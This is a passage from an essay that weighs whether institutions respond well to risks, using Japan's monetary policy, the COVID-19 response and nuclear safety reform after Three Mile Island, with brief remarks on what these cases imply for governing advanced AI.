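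Yudkowsky's friend was also right that population mattered. According to the comment that gives the unemployment figure, growth per working-age adult between 1992 and 2007 was 1.4 per cent a year in Japan and 2.0 per cent in the United States. Ueda similarly says that labour productivity in Japan grew about as fast as in other advanced economies, though more slowly than in the United States. Over those fifteen years, the gap with the United States adds up to lost output of about 70 per cent of one year's GDP, or roughly $3 trillion for an economy of Japan's size. Yudkowsky's "trillions" are therefore possible, but only if Japan could have matched the United States and tight money was nearly the whole reason it did not.

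Economists who try to isolate the effects of the easing mostly find that it helped. Carrière-Swallow, Kindberg-Hanlon and Smirnov (2025), in *Macroeconomic Effects and Spillovers from Bank of Japan Unconventional Monetary Policy*, measured how asset prices moved when the bank's announcements surprised investors. They found that unexpected easing raised economic activity and share prices and lowered unemployment. *Macroeconomic Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy in Japan*, which relies on three announcements that surprised investors, also finds that output and inflation rose.

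The bank's own review, which investingLive (2024) summarised, estimated that the easing had raised GDP by 1.3 to 1.8 per cent. In a $5 trillion economy that is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, so even ten years of that gain would total less than $1 trillion.

The programme also had drawbacks. In September 2024 the bank held more than half of all outstanding government bonds, according to Arab News Japan's *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024). Economists quoted there thought the review had neglected side effects such as looser government budgeting and delays in restructuring weak businesses. In the review, the bank conceded that the harm could grow and that the stimulus had changed public expectations less than planned. Kihara, in *BOJ bids farewell to Kuroda's radical experiment*, called this rare criticism by the bank of its past policies. Fukuda (2025), in *Short-run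 and Long-run Consequences of Unconventional Monetary Policy in Japan*, warns that extreme easing can damage an economy if it goes on for too long, even if it works well at first.

Yudkowsky's defenders can argue that Japan never properly tried the remedy, since inflation stayed low for so long. A commenter on Barnett's post fairly replies that even a partial remedy for a mistake that cost trillions should have had a noticeable effect. The critics were probably right that the bank should have created more money. But Yudkowsky greatly overstated how clearly events had proved them right, and he may have used the wrong test. Another commenter points out that Sumner wanted the bank to target nominal GDP, which is GDP before adjusting for inflation, and that it did begin to grow faster. If that was the right test, Yudkowsky chose a good expert but misjudged what would count as evidence for the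 expert's theory.

### When to defer to experts

Yudkowsky meant the Japanese case to refute what he calls modesty, the view that people should defer to experts or the majority because most of those who think they know better are wrong. The software developer Hal Finney defended a strong version, in which people adopt the majority opinion on most issues and depart from it only for very good reasons.

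Yudkowsky replied that how far to defer should depend on incentives. He would not second-guess the price of a widely traded share, but no one can profit by correcting a central bank's mistakes. He also argued that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than becoming an expert, just as guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and several Nobel laureates had also criticised Japan's policy, so Yudkowsky had sided with a respectable minority.

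Yudkowsky's most ambitious argument concerns the rule that people should judge their own reliability by the average reliability of everyone who makes a similar claim. Many dreamers believe they are awake. If a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming, then under this rule a man eating his breakfast should conclude that there is a one-in-three chance he is asleep. Yudkowsky concluded that the man may use the evidence that he is awake, even though a dreamer could claim to have the same evidence.

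Alexander agreed that such reasoning can go too far. About half of Americans reject evolution, but a biologist shouldn't therefore give it even odds. Still, he defended the outside view, which means judging your chances by how people in a similar position usually fare. His father used to come home from time-share presentations convinced he should buy one. His family would remind him that the buyers all regretted it and that the salespeople were very persuasive, and he didn't buy, even though he still found the pitch convincing.

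Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people outperform others and accomplish great things. Alexander thought this was the wrong test, because the point of modesty is to avoid disasters. He also compared the book to an investment guide that tells its readers to trust their own judgement but is meant only for Warren Buffett. The advice may be sound for Buffett, but other readers may wrongly think it applies to them.

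Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, doubted that anyone has to choose between the two approaches. In his *Book Review* he said Yudkowsky went "a bit overboard" against the outside view. He preferred the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock's best forecasters look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique, then combine what they find with the details of the event. McCluskey accepted that people can be too modest, and suggested that this is partly because doing nothing, or taking the default option, minimises blame, which is also the motive of Alexander's central banker.

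In *Why Be Contrarian?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that knowing institutions are broken doesn't tell an outsider which of two disagreeing experts is right. He agreed that broken institutions often give bad advice and that people can sometimes do better by acting for themselves, as when a driver with a satellite map ignores a road sign that officials put up to keep traffic away from local residents. But to choose between experts, he argued, the outsider must be a better judge than the experts themselves, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence that knowing about probability theory or common biases makes people that much better.

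Hanson's objection applies directly to Japan, where Yudkowsky had to choose between economists. It also applies to AI, because researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Even with overwhelming proof that governments and companies handle dangers badly, people would still need another way to decide which of those researchers to believe.

Yudkowsky warned that careless users of his ideas will detect inadequacy every time they look for it, whether or not it is there. In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he predicted that someone would "horribly misuse" its advice. His main safeguard was to bet on everything and learn from the results. He once lost $25 betting that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and he trusted their predictions more afterwards.

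A reader's comment under that chapter also points out that the book explains why a society might ignore a good idea, but an outsider needs to know how likely an ignored idea is to be good. Suppose that 1,000 proposals look promising and 50 of them would work. A badly broken system adopts only 10 of those 50 and rejects everything else. It misses four fifths of the good ideas, but only 40 of the 990 proposals it rejects would have worked. Someone who knew only that the system was broken and backed a rejected proposal at random would be wrong about 24 times out of 25.

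## The COVID-19 pandemic as a test of institutions

In the Japanese case, an outsider had to decide which economists to believe. The COVID-19 pandemic was an easier problem for institutions because most experts had agreed in advance that a dangerous new respiratory virus would appear sooner or later, and that governments would have to test people, isolate the infected and develop a vaccine. Gilman and Lakoff (2020), in *Unprepared*, mention dozens of pandemic exercises over two decades, including one that Johns Hopkins University helped run a few months before the outbreak. On 29 January 2020, Peter Navarro, an assistant to President Trump, warned in a memo of half a million deaths and trillions of dollars in losses, according to *Trumping the Centers for Disease Control*. By May 2022, the United States had recorded more than a million deaths.

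Pessimists about AI see the pandemic as a test that institutions should have passed, because officials and voters were in danger themselves and no powerful industry profited from spreading the virus. Optimists point out that, in the pandemic's first two years, vaccines arrived faster than almost anyone had forecast and several countries kept deaths very low.

Politicians did have one incentive not to act early. Measures against an epidemic work best when there are few cases, but if they work, the danger looks exaggerated afterwards. Gilman and Lakoff recall that critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of raising a false alarm over the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which killed about 18,000 people by the count at the time. An official who closes schools over a handful of cases risks the kind of blame that Alexander's central banker feared.

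### The missing month of testing

South Korea and the United States both found their first case on 20 January 2020. A week later, Korean officials called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting in Seoul's railway station, asked them for a test and promised quick approval. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the government approved the first one on 4 February. At first the United States kept pace. The FDA authorised a test from the CDC, the federal public health agency, on the same day, one day after the FDA received the complete application.

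The Korean test worked, but many American laboratories could not get the CDC's test to work. By 12 February, 26 public health laboratories had reported problems with one component. The FDA assumed that dozens of others were using the test successfully, until the CDC told it on 21 February that only seven were using it. No other test had authorisation until 29 February, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. By the middle of March, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people and the United States had run about 60,000 tests. South Korea had done about 30 times as much testing per person.

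The faulty kit came from a laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to the watchdog's second review, HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Staff thought other parts of the CDC had held back to keep their own teams together. In its hurry, the laboratory persuaded a sister laboratory to make the test's ingredients at the same time as copies of viral genetic material, although a trace of that material can make a clean sample look infected. It then shipped kits before it had finished checking them. An FDA official who visited blamed contamination, though the CDC could not determine the cause from its own analysis.

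A senior manager at the CDC could have moved seven more people without anyone else having to change anything, so none of this depended on an equilibrium. It looks more like the obstacle Aaronson described, in which one person could solve the problem but doesn't.

The lack of a substitute is closer to Yudkowsky's idea. American hospitals and universities often design tests for their own patients with little federal review, but declaring an emergency made the rules for such tests stricter. State laboratories had a further reason to wait. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, Florida health officials recall being warned that running their own test would put their federal funding at risk, and one says they did not act.

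Alberto Gutierrez, who ran the FDA's diagnostics office until 2017, told The Japan Times that the agency saw itself as the last defence against companies trying to profit from an emergency. FDA officials can expect blame if a bad test reaches the public, but an infection is much harder to trace to a test that nobody was allowed to use. The FDA was also uneven in its caution. The commentary *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* points out that the agency waived its usual manufacturing standards when it authorised the CDC's kit.

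The FDA denied that its rules had delayed testing, noting that only six laboratories used the looser policy in its first week (RAPS, 2020), though the watchdog counted seven. Many laboratories had no virus samples to check a test against, and 173 of the 226 developers who tried to get such material told the watchdog that it was difficult. This is a fair defence of the policy's first days, but 65 laboratories were using it by late March and 245 by 11 May. Many laboratories had not known that they could apply for authorisation, and a laboratory that expects a refusal has little reason to prepare a test. Gutierrez's worry was also justified. The FDA let companies sell antibody tests without review, and 164 were on the market by the end of April. Some were so poor that the FDA tightened the rules again in May.

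Nobody can say how many people died because of the missing month, but estimates from England show how many deaths a short delay could cause. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a modelling study, estimates that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down one week later would have raised them to 132,800. A separate model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, suggests that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 34,000 lives. An earlier lockdown might have left more people to catch the virus in the autumn, so some of these deaths might have been delayed rather than prevented.

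Earlier tests would have saved lives on this scale only if governments had acted on the results. Navarro's memo suggests that some governments might not have.

### Trials, approval and doses

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give half the volunteers a placebo and wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and waited for 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. In a human challenge trial, doctors infect volunteers on purpose, so a hundred people and a few weeks can be enough. The bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials in March 2020. A new group called 1Day Sooner then signed up tens of thousands of people willing to take part.

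Regulators and companies held back from challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. Doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. Results from healthy young people would not show whether a vaccine protected 80-year-olds, and a hundred volunteers are too few to reveal a rare side effect. Blame also mattered, because a volunteer who died would be an identifiable person whom a doctor had deliberately infected. Britain agreed to fund a challenge study in October 2020, and doctors infected the first volunteers in March 2021, three months after vaccination had begun. About half of the 36 volunteers caught the virus, and none became seriously ill.

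The refusal probably did less harm than its critics suggest. Britain took five months to go from funding a challenge trial to infecting the first volunteer. If it had started in April 2020 and worked at the same speed, doctors could have infected volunteers in September and had a vaccine result in October. Pfizer announced the result of its ordinary trial on 9 November. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people, so a challenge trial might have saved a few weeks. It would have saved much more time if somebody had prepared the method before the pandemic, or if the virus had been too rare for an ordinary trial to finish quickly.

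Approval also took three weeks. Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December, nine days after Britain had approved the same vaccine. In October the FDA had also told companies that it wanted half of the participants in a trial to be observed for at least two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within that time. The agency also had to reassure people who suspected Trump of rushing a vaccine out before the election and might otherwise have refused it. About 2,000 Americans a day were dying during those three weeks. But the country gave only about 3 million doses by the end of December, when officials had promised 20 million, so earlier approval would at first have protected few people beyond health workers and residents of nursing homes. Still, thousands of those residents were dying every week, so starting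 even slightly earlier would have been worthwhile.

More was at stake in the dispute over doses. The new vaccines required two injections three or four weeks apart, and supplies were short. Suppose one dose gives 80 per cent protection and two give 95 per cent. A country with 100 million doses can give two each to 50 million people, which is equivalent to fully protecting 47.5 million. If it instead gives one each to 100 million people and postpones the second, that is equivalent to fully protecting 80 million. Postponing is better whenever one dose gives more than half the protection of two and that protection lasts until the second dose arrives.

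On 30 December 2020, Britain decided to allow up to 12 weeks between vaccine doses. Five days later the FDA, with similar experts and the same evidence, rejected the idea because the trials had not tested it. Its concern was reasonable, since the Pfizer trial had measured protection from a single dose for only three weeks. In a simulation published in 2021, Santiago Romero-Brufau and colleagues found that postponing the second dose saved lives if one dose gave at least 80 per cent protection but had no benefit at 70 per cent. Later studies supported Britain's choice, because people who waited longer for the second dose produced more antibodies.

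### How governments bought speed

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine less than 11 months later. The previous record was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million including deaths that countries did not report as COVID-19. Their model probably overstates the benefit, since people without a vaccine would have been more careful, but even half the lower figure would be 7.2 million deaths prevented.

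A company normally waits for a vaccine trial to succeed before building a factory, because the factory is wasted if the vaccine fails. Suppose a factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 20 per cent chance of working. A company that builds early wastes the money four times out of five, an expected loss of $400 million. It will take that risk only if building early would add more than $2 billion in profit when the vaccine works. During a pandemic, getting a vaccine a few months sooner is worth far more than that to everyone else. Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues (2021) valued the capacity to make a vaccine early at about $5,800 for each person it could vaccinate in a year, while companies were charging between $6 and $40. Because companies could collect so little of the benefit, they had no reason to build as early, or on as large a scale, as the world needed.

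Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, closed much of this gap with public money. Moderna received about $1 billion for development and trials, which moved the risk of failure to taxpayers, and then an order for 100 million doses at about $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no American money for development and kept that risk itself. In July it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which guaranteed it a buyer, but the government would pay only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The government backed six vaccines, expecting some to fail.

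The same president and the same FDA were in charge during the testing failure in February 2020 and the vaccine success that December, which suggests that a government's general competence is not a reliable guide to how it will perform. Incentives had much to do with the difference. Laboratories risked losing their funding if they tested in February, while vaccine makers could expect billions of dollars.

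The money worked partly because the virus turned out to be a fairly easy target, and researchers had already learned how to stabilise its surface protein while working on MERS, a related disease. Governments have spent far more than a year and a great deal of money trying to get an HIV vaccine, without success. The contracts also gave rich countries first claim on the doses. Watson's team estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each had vaccinated a fifth of its people in 2021, as an international scheme had planned.

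### Why some countries did better

Official death counts are hard to compare because some countries tested very little. Researchers therefore use excess deaths, the number of deaths beyond what earlier years would predict. An international team estimated in *The Lancet* in 2022 that there were 18.2 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, or about 120 a year per 100,000 people. The rate was about 735 in Bolivia and about 179 in the United States. Australia had about 38 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people than expected, partly because its border closures and lockdowns also stopped influenza.

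These differences had little to do with official measures of readiness. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on laboratories, emergency plans, hospital capacity and other measures, and ranked the United States first and Britain second. In a 2022 study, also in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky, Joseph Dieleman and colleagues compared infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, after allowing for differences in age, wealth and other conditions. They found no meaningful link between scores on such indices and these outcomes. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, and the richer ones among them also vaccinated more people. If trust itself caused the difference, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 40 per cent,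 and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by 13 per cent.

That condition is far from certain, because the study compared countries at one time and did not observe what happened when trust rose or fell. People may trust a government because it is competent, so competence could explain both the trust and the lower infection rate. The study also left most of the variation in infections unexplained.

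Defenders of the index replied that its critics had used misleading death counts, since well-prepared countries find and report more of their deaths. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, compared age-adjusted excess deaths and found that countries with higher scores did better on average. The United States still did much worse than its score predicted. The index may therefore measure useful equipment but not whether leaders will use it.

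Experience of an earlier outbreak seems to have helped more. In 2015 South Korea had 186 cases of MERS and 38 deaths, and the public was furious at the government's slow, secretive response. Officials who remembered that anger organised the meeting at the railway station. Taiwan, which had a serious outbreak of the related disease SARS in 2003, recorded fewer than ten COVID-19 deaths in 2020 in a population of about 24 million.

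But only a handful of places had this experience, and several were islands or had borders that were easy to close. New Zealand had had no comparable outbreak and recorded about 25 deaths that year. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which then did better than the United States against COVID-19 but far worse than Taiwan. Hong Kong applied the lessons of SARS well for two years, then had one of the world's highest death rates in early 2022, when the Omicron variant reached a population in which most people over 80 were unvaccinated. Hong Kong had learned from SARS how to keep a virus out, but not how to persuade people to get vaccinated, since there had never been a SARS vaccine.

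### From the pandemic to AI

The pessimistic reading owes much to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former professional card player who wrote weekly posts about the pandemic and now writes mostly about AI. In "Covid-19: My Current Model" (2020), he argued that authorities demanded "sacrifices to the gods", visible hardships that showed they were taking the pandemic seriously, with little regard for whether each one reduced infections. He wanted to abolish the FDA and blamed the American failures on civilizational inadequacy. He was often ahead of official advice, but his pessimism sometimes misled him. In December 2020 he thought a new variant would probably cause a huge American wave in the spring, but vaccination kept it small.

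One reader objected that human civilization is present in every country, so it cannot explain why the United States did so much worse than others. The reply was that the claim concerned one particular civilization, which had fallen short of what a well-functioning one would do. This reply preserves the claim that a civilization fell short, but it weakens the forecast for humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky draws conclusions about humanity from examples in Japan and America, which he cannot do if each example shows only what is wrong with that country.

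The variation between countries is more reassuring when fewer of them have to succeed. New Zealand could protect its people while other governments failed, and one or two successful vaccines from anywhere could serve the whole world. If Yudkowsky is right about AI, one failure is enough to defeat restraint, as in the game of the five firms. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 90 per cent chance of controlling the developers in their territory. The chance that all ten succeed is only 35 per cent. At present, however, the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China, and the chance that two governments both succeed is 81 per cent. In that case, the American record in the pandemic matters far more than the excellent record of New Zealand or Taiwan.

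Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, compared the pandemic to a slow AI takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A slow takeoff is a gradual arrival of advanced AI, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Many people find this less frightening than a sudden leap because it leaves time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all three advantages and most institutions had wasted them. Governments had seen SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but few used it to build up testing or stocks of protective equipment. In March 2020, many people were still calling the virus "just like the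 flu". She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

Her critics replied that the pandemic was a poor match for a slow takeoff, because officials had to solve many new problems within weeks, whereas a slow takeoff would give them years. But governments had also had years before 2020 to stock masks and plan for mass testing, and most had neglected to do so. Some critics added that the FDA's habits prove little because different agencies would handle AI. That is true of the FDA's particular rules, but any regulator that gets more blame for what it permits than for what it prevents will have similar habits. With AI that bias could even be useful, because the pessimists want somebody to say no. The FDA's caution was harmful in February 2020 because delay let the virus spread, whereas delaying a dangerous AI model would limit the harm.

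In a later follow-up, Krakovna found some grounds for hope. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, but she thought governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus. She inferred that smaller AI disasters might teach institutions to respond better, at least to warnings like those they have already seen. South Korea's response after MERS supports her inference, and Hong Kong's trouble with vaccination shows why the limit to familiar warnings matters.

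### What governments did afterwards

Britain's public inquiry published its first report in July 2024. It found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", influenza, with a single strategy dating from 2011 and no test-and-trace system that it could expand quickly. It also found that advisers had too little freedom to disagree and fell into groupthink. In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry called the response "too little, too late" and said that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England in the first wave. That number is the difference between the two figures in the first English model. The findings are frank, but the first came more than four years after the outbreak, and the government still has to act on them.

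International rules have changed a little. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the treaty that obliges countries to report outbreaks, took effect in September 2025 and created a formal category of pandemic emergency. In May 2025, WHO member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, but countries cannot put it into practice until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

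The quarrel over the annex is about trust. A country that discovers a new virus can bargain with it only until it shares the sample. Once companies have the genetic sequence, they can sell their vaccines to whoever pays most, so a promise to share the vaccines later is worth little unless it can be enforced. Developing countries therefore want manufacturers to sign binding contracts, Cullinan (2026) reported in September in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. African countries go further, proposing that samples and data stay with the country or region that supplies them and that companies get access only after signing. Others argue that companies may be able to obtain the sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that countries will share quickly only when they can see what they get in return, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat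 Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In September 2026 they were still discussing basics such as which pathogens the annex should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that there was some convergence but no consensus, and that several delegations saw no reason to rush. One of the agreement's architects had just warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After another round in November, member states said they would finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

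The agreement will not bind the United States, whose government paid for much of the vaccine effort. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and the WHO lost its largest donor. Contracts with manufacturers could still bind American companies that choose to sign them, which is another argument for the developing countries' approach.

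Spending has also fallen short. The Biden administration drew up a $65 billion plan for pandemic preparedness in 2021 and asked Congress for about half of it as part of a larger bill. Negotiations cut that to about $2.7 billion, and the bill never passed. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare properly, and the international fund for them started with about $2 billion. For comparison, a pandemic that would cost the United States $5 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $50 billion a year.

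*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, an online essay, cites shortfalls like these as evidence for the claim in its title. It originally put the economic loss at $82 trillion over five years, but the author corrected this after a reader traced the figure to the worst of four scenarios that forecasters had drawn up in May 2020. Another reader objected that spending is a poor measure of learning, because some of the most useful reforms, such as removing obstacles to challenge trials, would cost almost nothing. Someone else pointed to the national inquiries. A few thought that governments had overreacted and should learn restraint, which shows that people can draw different lessons from the same disaster.

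Most of the large programmes to prepare for the next pandemic had never existed, so governments may have cared little about it even during COVID-19, rather than cared and then forgotten. Voters give them little reason to care. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the party in power for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. They also estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

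## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: reform driven by a crisis

Voters give governments little reason to prepare for disasters, but an accident gave the companies that ran America's nuclear plants a reason to do so. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody died. By the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, although no law required it. Over the next 25 years the plants became far more reliable. This is about the best example of institutions learning, because the industry had ignored clear warnings but changed after a single accident.

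### The accident and the warnings before it

At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. A relief valve had opened to let out excess pressure and then stuck. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it closed, so the operators thought it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on to replace it, but the operators cut them back because a gauge read high and they had been trained to worry about too much water. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

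Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had made the same mistake with the pumps. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. In early 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned colleagues that the same error at full power could leave the core uncovered. He asked for new instructions to operators, but the company had still not sent them thirteen months later.

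The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had also missed chances to act. It had known for some time about many of the deficiencies behind the accident, according to GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) explains that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected safety as a whole. If a problem affected several plants, the agency labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it, which made widespread faults easier to postpone.

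The Kemeny Commission thought the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy* recounts testimony from a manufacturer's head of training, who was proud of having barred engineers from teaching operators and said nobody could understand the engineers.

### Hostages of each other

Before the accident, each utility ran its plants with little interest in anyone else's. In 1979 the utilities discovered that an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owners of the best. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard history of INPO, takes its title from that discovery. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year, and other plants of the same make had to close for modifications.

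Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of 26 utilities can save $10 million a year by neglecting safety, and that this raises the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost that utility $2 billion and each of the other 25 $1 billion. The neglect adds $2 million a year to the careless utility's own expected losses, so it still comes out $8 million ahead. It also adds $25 million a year to the combined expected losses of the others. Because they are hostages to its carelessness, they have a good reason to find out who is careless and impose a penalty of more than $8 million a year.

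The commentator Jack Devanney traces the shared risk to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes all reactor owners contribute if one has an accident too costly for its own insurance. That can be only part of the explanation, since in 1979 the law limited the contribution to $5 million per reactor, much less than a long shutdown would cost. The Act had also required these contributions for several years before INPO was founded, and the public could have turned against nuclear power at any time. So the accident mainly made an existing shared risk impossible to overlook. Olson's theory helps explain why the utilities then acted on it, since they were a fairly small group and each had a great deal at stake.

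### Inspections, grades and insurance

The fullest short description of INPO is in the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico and considered whether the oil industry could build a similar organization. At that time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched people work and tested operators in a simulator. INPO matched industry salaries, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they were inspecting, while government inspectors often don't. The loaned and visiting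 inspectors also took good ideas back to their own companies.

Each plant then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) dates the practice to a 1983 meeting of chief executives, after which they asked for a clearer idea of where they stood. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives alone in a room and read out every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1. This made poor grades common knowledge among the people best placed to do something about them, and some offered to lend staff to the struggling plants.

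Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to seek good grades, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged well-rated plants less. No utility has left INPO. One that did would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equally good supervision, and would probably have lost its cover. If a member ignored INPO's advice, INPO could go to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership, though by 2007 INPO had never needed to do so. INPO also told the NRC about serious problems, and the NRC had the legal power to close a plant.

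The public never sees the grades. Secrecy makes it easier for managers to be frank, but outsiders have to take INPO's judgement on trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's authority was weak at first. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during the first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more power. Its hardest test came at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company.

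The oil spill investigators wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close Peach Bottom in 1987. INPO looks less effective in the chronology that its president, Zack Pate, sent to the utility's board. The chronology survives because Austin (1988), a senior executive at the utility, forwarded it to the NRC. The plant kept running throughout 1985 and 1986, although INPO had reported declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5, after a visit in December 1985. Pate wrote to the chief executive and went to see him, and INPO raised the grade to 4 in late 1986.

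The plant was shut down because of a tip. The utility had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional, and when managers ignored what the engineers told them, the engineers went to the regulator. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency heard on 24 March that operators were sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down within 36 hours. Staff had been dozing on duty for at least five months, and their supervisors either knew or should have known. Witnesses in the company's inquiry described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

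INPO mattered more after the shutdown. The utility blamed the operators and submitted a recovery plan that left its senior managers in place. Pate wrote to the board that the trouble started at headquarters, and asked the company to send his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC recorded that the company produced a full response only after "considerable prodding" from the agency and others. The $1.25 million fine was then the largest in the agency's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The reactors stayed shut for two years.

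Peer reviewers had found the problem at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but peer pressure could not fix it without a regulator able to shut the plant down. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticizes that regulator, the NRC, for being far more lenient when staff were again found sleeping on duty in 2007.

### How much INPO improved safety

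In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut itself down automatically six times a year. By 2007 most reactors had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell by a factor of seven. Plants' output rose from 63 per cent of what they could have produced at full power all year to more than 91 per cent. These are INPO's own figures, but the improvement is too large to be explained by how INPO counted.

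INPO's share of the credit is much less clear, because there is no comparison group of American plants that stayed outside it. The NRC also tightened its rules on training and control rooms after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits anti-nuclear campaigners, who had learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants, and tougher enforcement, which came under attack in Congress in the 1990s. Jeff Place of INPO said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserved most of the credit.

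The utilities also had a commercial motive. Raising output from 63 to 91 per cent of capacity means selling about 44 per cent more electricity from the same plant, and every avoided shutdown contributes to that gain. Much of what INPO asked for therefore paid for itself. This makes the reform weaker evidence that companies will give something up for safety, which pessimists say AI companies will not do.

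Fewer shutdowns do not prove that a meltdown became less likely, either. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for more than 4,000 since without another meltdown. If the old risk was one in 500 per reactor-year, that record would be almost impossible without real improvement. But one accident is a poor guide to the old risk. If it was one in 5,000, there was a 10 per cent chance of at least one meltdown by 1979 and a 45 per cent chance of none in the next 4,000 reactor-years, even without any improvement.

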